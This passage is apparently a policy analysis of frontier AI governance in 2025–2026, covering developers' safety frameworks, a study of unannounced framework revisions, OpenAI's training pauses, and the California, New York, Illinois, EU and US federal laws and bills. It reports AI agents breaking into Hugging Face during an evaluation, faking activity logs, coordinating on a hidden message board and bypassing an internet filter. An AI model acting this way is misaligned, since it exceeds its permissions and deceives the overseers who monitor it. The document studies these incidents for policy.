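Even so, Williams and Freund listed more reasons for concern than for approval. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argued that a pause would have sent a much stronger signal than a report that called the risk unacceptable and then justified the release. They also worried that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness, and that Anthropic would still set its own goals and grade its own progress. They suggested easy promises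 that Anthropic could have made regardless of its competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. They added that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

Some people worried less than others when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because they had already doubted that it would carry out the pause. Those who had taken the wording literally lost the most. If the doubters were right, the promise had given less protection than it appeared to, and dropping it reduced safety less than the headlines implied.

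### How openly developers revise their promises

Anthropic at least announced its change at length. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu studied how fully developers report the changes they make to their frameworks. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers and traced 710 commitments through them. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who must act, how strong the duty is, or what happens after a test. For each material change, he checked whether a reader could learn from the developer's changelog or announcement that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

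Eight of the twelve pairs came with such an account. The other four were from xAI, which published none. In the eight, Zhu found that readers could not clearly identify 64% of the 392 material changes from the account. The accounts gave no hint of 30% of the changes, and for another 34% they mentioned only the general type of commitment or left out the direction or substance of the change. For instance, Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling in the rate of progress from its threshold for AI research, and its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

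Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu found that developers did not clearly announce 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. The revision that produced Anthropic's version 3.0 contained 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 added a new one. The announcement left out 27 of the 86 changes, including the end of a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Cyberattacks had been on that list.

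The 75% figure excludes the 173 new commitments that Zhu counted. With those included, weakenings make up a little under half of all material changes. Developers added new commitments while they weakened old ones, so the 75% figure does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall. A weakening also does not always reduce safety, since a developer may drop a requirement that served no purpose.

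A larger weakness is that a Claude model did the first round of coding, and other runs and versions of Claude did the reliability checks. Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases himself, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude is made by Anthropic, whose policy supplies two of the twelve pairs.

Agreement was good on which changes were material, but weaker on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. On that question, the two models brought in as a final check agreed with Zhu's codes at about 0.6 in the difficult cases, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or partly announced, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure.

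Zhu also had nothing to compare the figures with, so he cannot say whether other industries revise their standards more openly. He adds that silence does not prove an intention to conceal. People who write a changelog tend to describe the themes of a revision and may not notice every commitment that changed. But that would not explain why weakenings went unannounced more often than strengthenings. Zhu suggests that organisations are quicker to describe what they add than what they loosen. The study bears on the credibility problem because it shows that a developer can usually alter its promises without outsiders noticing each change, which makes doing so less risky. It does not show that developers weaken their promises because a threshold is near.

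### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI held back several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, which suggests that competition does not always win.

The clearest case of a threshold prompting a developer to act came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that it also stopped internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI had defined the Critical level long before, and it acted before it was certain the model had reached it, as a commitment with a buffer requires. It began a limited release on 3 September. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

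The threshold was probably not the only cause. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, so its staff had a recent reason to take the danger seriously. The interruption also affected only some of the work and ended within four weeks. As with Anthropic's misuse filters, the developer accepted a moderate burden.

An incident seems to have caused the August pause in training. On 18 August OpenAI said it had suspended, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, a stage in which models learn from scored attempts at tasks. Axios linked the announcement to the July attack in its headline, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI adds that it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. The concern over Astra's rating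 may have contributed, since the two pauses overlapped. But the company was responding mainly to something its agents had done, and it used its judgement to decide how long to pause.

The September pause also followed an incident, though news reports differ on which one. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use that involved tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which leaves the decision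 with OpenAI.

These pauses are good evidence that a developer will stop for a few weeks when its own systems have just misbehaved in ways that outsiders can see. Continuing would also clearly hurt its reputation and draw attention from regulators. Anthropic's old policy could have required a pause of years, before any visible harm, because of a test result that outsiders might not believe. OpenAI's actions in 2026 don't show that a company would accept such a pause.

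OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. A capability threshold would not necessarily have caught this problem, because it measures what a model can do, not whether the model respects its limits. Shelving the model on the evidence of internal tests, before the public had used it, is closer to what supporters of if-then commitments hoped for than a pause after an attack. But the decision was a fresh judgement by the people in charge that month.

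## Laws that require disclosure first

A developer with a voluntary framework decides how much to tell outsiders about its tests, incidents and changes to the framework. Disclosure-first laws limit that freedom. California adopted the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar ones.

### How disclosure is supposed to lead to rules

Each developer publishes the capability thresholds it uses and the safeguards it promises. It also publishes its test results when it releases a model, and reports serious incidents to a government office. Officials, researchers and journalists can then compare companies, check whether they keep their promises, and see which tests and safeguards work. Legislators use these findings to decide whether to impose limits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which informed SB 53, calls such measures "evidence-generating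 policy".

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires only the early steps. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining, among other things, how they set thresholds, what safeguards they apply, how they protect model weights and how they use outside assessors. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

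With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. Developers that pass the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents.

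Developers decide most of what they disclose under SB 53. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer could apparently comply by saying that it makes little use of outside assessors. It may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, as long as it describes what it removed and keeps the full text for five years.

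The later steps depend much more on officials' choices. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and, from 1 January 2027, send the legislature and governor an annual summary without company names. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. But no official has to recommend whether those developers should face limits, and the legislature does not have to act on anything it receives. In the bill's opening findings, lawmakers wrote that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but they did not turn this into a general duty of care.

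### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California's legislature had first tried a stricter design. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to write safety plans and follow them. According to Transformer, this would have enforced companies' own if-then commitments without dictating their content. But the bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and the attorney general could have demanded the unredacted audit report, according to the bill digest on LegiPlex, a legislative database.

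Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that eight California members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the bill, calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical". OpenAI's leaders also opposed it. Elon Musk and several AI safety groups supported it, and Anthropic wrote, without much certainty, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology industry association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He also warned that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. But he said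 that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting to protect the public.

That month he asked three scholars to help the state develop a better approach: the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. They led the group that wrote *The California Report*, published in final form in June 2025. The group took no position on any bill. Its main contribution to the dispute was to widen the definition of evidence beyond observed harms to include simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries. The group argued that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great damage.

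The group cited the tobacco and energy industries as examples of what goes wrong when companies control the evidence. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and oil companies misrepresented what they knew about the climate. The group was careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives. It concluded that governments should use companies' expertise while giving outsiders ways to check their claims, an approach it called "trust but verify". It recommended public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

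### What changed in the second bill

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted much of this advice but left out several of SB 1047's requirements.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for developers above $500 million in revenue |
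| Limit on release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Only the limits in the developer's own framework |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

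SB 1047's highest penalties would have applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum for a first violation would have been $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing power to train. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that can incur it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller developers have duties under SB 53 but do not face this penalty.

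Late amendments weakened SB 53 by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and tying most reportable incidents to actual harm (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic endorsed the bill before its final vote. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

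### How much the design explains

California's legislature passed both bills and Governor Gavin Newsom decided on both, so the comparison is more controlled than most in politics. The obvious explanation is that Newsom would accept a disclosure law but not one with audits and a limit on release. New York is a similar case. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the act closer to SB 53. But New York is not independent evidence, because by then Hochul had California's law to copy.

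The evidence was also stronger in 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. More developers had published frameworks, so a law requiring them meant less new work for these companies. Newsom had commissioned the advice that the new bill drew on, which made the bill easier for him to sign and harder to dismiss as speculative. Legislators had learned from the fight over SB 1047 what to avoid. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several states had moved from liability towards transparency, partly in response to that controversy.

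Newsom also did not insist on one of his objections to SB 1047. SB 53 still uses computing power to decide which models it covers, so it too can miss a small but dangerous model.

The design probably explains a good part of the outcome, because people who doubt the risk can still agree that companies should report dangerous events. But SB 53 was also weaker and cheaper to comply with, and it is hard to separate the effect of the design from the effect of these differences. A bill that kept the annual audits and dropped the limit on release might also have passed. A bill with an audit requirement passed in Illinois less than a year later.

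### The laws in New York and Illinois

*New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the differences between New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 "minor but meaningful". New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and its penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53.

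Illinois's SB 315 also closely follows the California model, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The law's main addition is a requirement that AI companies have an independent third party audit their safety practices. No other US jurisdiction legally requires this, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

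| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| Covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for the largest | Large developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Published | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework and transparency reports | Safety framework |
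| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required |

Dunne thinks the three laws look like a deliberately coordinated set. In Congress, a draft federal bill closely tracks them.

The spread of these laws supports one part of the case for starting with disclosure, because a modest law in one state gave others something to extend. It gives less support to the idea that disclosed evidence leads to stricter rules. Illinois enacted its audit requirement six months before California's first official summary of incidents was due, so Illinois legislators could not have been responding to that summary.

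### What California has learned so far

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Companies were already publishing system cards for their major models, and a system card counts as the required report if it contains the right information. So developers would probably have published much of what they have released since January anyway. The law mainly adds possible penalties for companies that make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or fail to follow their frameworks.

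In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. Part of the dispute concerned a statement in OpenAI's safety report on the model, and OpenAI said it had complied. Disclosure let a small group compare a company's promise with its conduct and argue publicly about the difference. But only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and his office would not say whether it was investigating.

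In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The definition covers theft of model weights and loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

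One category of reportable incident does not require harm. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Their test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of the company running it, so the exception for evaluations may not apply. The state could still reasonably conclude that the deception did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. But the wording is unclear enough that a developer acting in good faith might not know whether to report.

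Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. As the bill's author and a candidate for Congress, he has an interest in saying so, but the bill's text gives him some support. Developers would have had to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm because a model acted on its own, without a user's request. They might have disputed whether the attack demonstrably increased that risk, but they could not have avoided reporting it on the grounds that nobody was hurt. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack, since an annual audit could easily have missed a flaw in one test environment.

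Most of the public evidence about the attack came from the companies involved and from investigators OpenAI chose to admit. OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether its safeguards and response were adequate. They still found a lot, including the hidden message board that the agents used. But the company under investigation decided which questions they could ask, the problem that *The California Report* proposed outside verification to solve.

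Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the EU's rules and found that it also does not require developers to report near misses and has no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold (summarised in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since referred to 80 known incidents at OpenAI. A regulator who saw a series of minor escapes over several months might have intervened before the larger one, but SB 53 did not require anyone to report them.

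Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a supporter of the law who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The confidentiality rules make this uncertainty hard to resolve. Incident reports, whistleblower complaints and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law, and the official summaries will be anonymous. There are good security reasons for this, but with only a few large developers and few reportable incidents, an anonymous summary may contain very little.

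### Enforcement and the rules that followed

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and, at the end of September, subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company. The suit claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, which does not mention a claim under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

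Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, and that he is seeking $2,500 per violation. If he succeeds, general business law will have limited how a developer tests its models before the legislature used any evidence from SB 53 to do so. Disclosure may still help him, because he argues that OpenAI told the public its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight. A company's published assurances are useful to a prosecutor even if he is enforcing a different law from the one that requires some of them.

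The attack also changed some positions on the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August, OpenAI asked the state to amend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for potential serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that by early October, Newsom had ordered state agencies to speed up AI oversight, called for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents and signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards. Two years earlier, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

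New evidence led to new rules and proposals, as supporters of disclosure-first laws had predicted. But the decisive evidence was an attack on another company, and the public learned of the attack without SB 53's reporting system.

### Whether a report can be a trigger

A capability threshold is useful because everyone knows beforehand what crossing it will require. Critics of disclosure-first laws object that a report triggers no such agreed response, so the state can learn of a danger before deciding what to do about it. If a developer reports that its model deceived it, the Office of Emergency Services must review the report, but the developer can carry on as before unless its own framework requires otherwise.

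Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and so far it has been largely right. Newsom conceded that the bill "does a little, not enough".

Schwab and colleagues found the same weakness when they examined twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU. Governments there tended to build the capacity to observe general-purpose models without imposing duties on the companies that make them, and almost none of the official evaluation bodies in the sample had the power to act on what they found.

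Supporters reply that before a government can write a sensible trigger, it needs definitions, a way to receive reports, officials who understand them, and some record of which thresholds have proved useful. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a "critical first step" that generates evidence for later policy. Singer and Cuéllar also worked on *The California Report*, so they are defending an approach they helped design. But they accept that California must strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

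OpenAI's proposed amendment illustrates this reply. It identifies a specific kind of conduct that developers should look for, and legislators could add it to SB 53, which already has definitions and an office ready to receive reports. Without that law, they would have had to create all of this while arguing about the attack.

The law also protects whistleblowers, a source of evidence that companies do not control. A developer may not punish employees responsible for assessing or managing serious risks for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

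SB 53 does contain a kind of trigger, because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer promises not to release a model above a threshold until certain safeguards are ready, releasing it without them violates state law. Breaking the promise therefore risks a legal penalty, though a small one, as well as the developer's reputation. But the developer can change the promise. On a plain reading of the law, it could loosen a threshold, release the model and publish the new framework up to 30 days later. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause, and the law did not prevent this because the company published its new policy and its reasons.

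The reply also depends on lawmakers having enough time to act. California's first official incident summary is due more than two years after the veto of SB 1047, and any limits based on it would need separate legislation. The writer for Transformer warned in 2024 that lawmakers may be too late if they wait until a model crosses a dangerous threshold and then take another 24 months to pass a law. Disclosure can shorten the drafting, but it cannot guarantee that a majority will agree to act. Legislators could reduce the delay by attaching a modest consequence to certain reports now, such as an independent investigation whose scope the developer does not control. That would commit them to finding out more when a warning arrives, without requiring them to decide in advance which models are too dangerous to release.

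## Laws that would let a government stop a model on defined evidence

SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it do not specify what should happen after a worrying report. Conditional regulation sets the response in advance, for example by giving an official the power to restrict a model, withdraw it or halt its development.

Drafters of such a law have to decide what evidence is needed, how strong it must be, who finds it, who decides what to do, and how fast they can act. These choices affect one another. The law can accept weak evidence if the restriction is short and easy to reverse. If it requires strong evidence, someone has to start looking for it early, or the decision will come too late to prevent the harm.

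The table applies these five questions to the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, to the FRONTIER Act (a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives), and to a draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in October 2026.

| | EU AI Act and code | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | Law, enforceable since August | In committee | Not introduced |
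| What evidence | A systemic risk to the EU | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | The same figures, with three causes |
| How strong | "Serious and substantiated concern" to require mitigation | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding | The risk must be foreseeable and imminent |
| Who finds it | The developer, the European Commission or its experts | Licensed evaluators or the Commerce Department | Registered evaluators or the Commerce Department |
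| Who decides | The Commission | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge |
| How fast | No fixed deadline | As soon as the developer receives the order | Evaluators report within 72 hours, then the court decides |

### The European Union's powers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A model falls into the Act's strictest category, "systemic risk", if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

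The Commission needs more than this to stop a model. It can demand documents from the developer. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation with a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

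The Act requires "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk. To restrict or recall a model, it requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. The Act doesn't specify a number of deaths or a probability. This vagueness could help the Commission act when the evidence is inconclusive, because it does not have to prove that a catastrophe is close. But developers have little idea of what would lead to a recall, and the Commission has no deadline for deciding.

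The code of practice adds something closer to an if-then commitment. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. Each signatory must define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The signatory may continue developing or releasing the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

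Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Each developer writes its own tiers and decides what is acceptable, as it does under a voluntary framework, so the code could also be criticized as too lenient. But the Commission can check that decision with its own tests and fine the developer if it has broken the Act, which no outsider could do under Anthropic's old policy.

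### The FRONTIER Act

Rep. Obernolte's office (2026) announced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had taken it from a 269-page draft they published in June. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, Trahan wrote that the announcement of the cyber abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had motivated her to support the June draft, so a demonstrated capability influenced a legislator before any formal trigger existed.

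The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers three ways a model could do this. It could give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It could carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

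Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator could see unredacted records and would also evaluate models that the company used only internally. If it determined that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary would have to consider an emergency order but would not have to issue one. The Secretary could also issue an order without a referral.

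The bill limits how long an order based on weak evidence can last. On a preliminary determination, the Secretary could immediately suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A longer suspension would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding on current facts. A developer that ignored an order could face penalties of $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

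This is a sensible way to handle the grey zone, because officials get 45 days to investigate a risk and carry the burden of proof if they want longer. Courts could not review the first order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds, so a mistaken order could delay a developer by more than a month.

The bill's wording is looser than the table suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is itself a risk of harm. Read literally, a risk that exists today would qualify, even if the harm might be a year away. A judge might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, so the sponsors would do well to settle the question in the text.

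Some of the bill's other choices are harder to defend. Officials could raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law. Evaluators would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which requires estimating the probabilities that people dispute. The bill requires the Secretary to apply published test methods before making a finding, but only if the Secretary has published any.

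The most contentious part overrides state law. It targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. States could not impose new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Roll Call (2026) reported that the June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The July version covers fewer subjects but has no end date. The June draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

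Supporters argue that one national standard is better than a patchwork of state rules. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin adds that the bill targets only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Asking states to give up their power to add rules in exchange for the federal power looks reasonable if that power works. If a Secretary never used it, states would get very little in return.

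### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico obtained Anthropic's draft and reported on it on 16 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk above the same $1 billion or 50-person threshold. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

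The greatest difference from the FRONTIER Act is that a judge would decide whether to stop a model. Evaluators who found such a risk would tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To stop the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that companies could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

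A judge is less likely than a cabinet member to stop a model for political reasons. But unless the court acted quickly, the model would stay in use while the judge weighed contested technical evidence, so delay would favour the developer under the draft as reported. Delay would hurt the developer under the FRONTIER Act, because the model would stop before the dispute was argued.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, Reuters reports. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a model could pose a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage and still fall below the proposal's threshold. Any numerical threshold has this problem, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same one. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* raises a stronger objection,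 that a company the bill would regulate wrote the bill.

A comparison with Anthropic's earlier proposal supports that concern. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, listed several possible grounds for action, including a finding of significant catastrophic risk that remained despite safeguards, a developer's failure to complete its evaluations, and an evaluator's lack of independence, time or access. In those cases an agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem.

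Under grounds like these, a developer that avoided testing could not benefit from the lack of evidence. The government would only have to prove that nobody had checked the model properly, not that the model was dangerous. According to Politico, the October draft allows the government to block a model only for an imminent risk of disaster. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals. Much of it does, but the framework had offered a much more practical trigger for cases where a model's danger is unclear.

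The framework also named automated AI research as a fourth area of risk, mainly because it could speed up the other three, but the draft's list of causes leaves it out. The framework said that Congress should override state laws only with a federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures the framework proposed. The draft probably does not meet this condition, since it appears to leave out some of those measures.

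### Where the federal bills stood in December 2026

None of the federal bills has become law. The latest action listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

A Senate bill negotiated by Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar came closer to agreement but then stalled. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a "duty of care" under which the Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would then carry part of the burden of proof even without a dangerous test result. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would have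 let the government block unsafe models and override state laws. The negotiators may have had different scopes in mind, since Semafor quotes Cruz describing the bill as addressing biological or nuclear threats.

By late September, Cruz and Klobuchar both considered the talks at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Newsquawk, relaying the congressional news outlet Punchbowl, attributes the delay to disagreements with Anthropic. Advocacy groups had already asked the Senate for more. In a letter of 16 September, ARI (2026) and its co-signatories called for binding safety standards set by the government rather than companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress.

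Democrats won the midterm elections and will control Congress from January. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI, while Cruz hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk. But on 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could end up in a final law. Lawmakers also had not agreed on whether to override state laws. President Trump, who prefers "self-policing" by the industry, could veto whatever they pass.

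### The June 2026 suspension

The US government has already stopped a company's models without any of these laws. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, Reuters reports. According to The News International, Anthropic said access to two models stopped on 12 June because of export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreign countries or people. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day.

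Both reports identify the legal tool the government used, but neither gives a test result, threshold or finding about what the models could do. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government had discovered a serious danger, misjudged one, or acted for some other reason. The last possibility is hard to dismiss because the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, though the ban is not evidence that the two decisions were connected.

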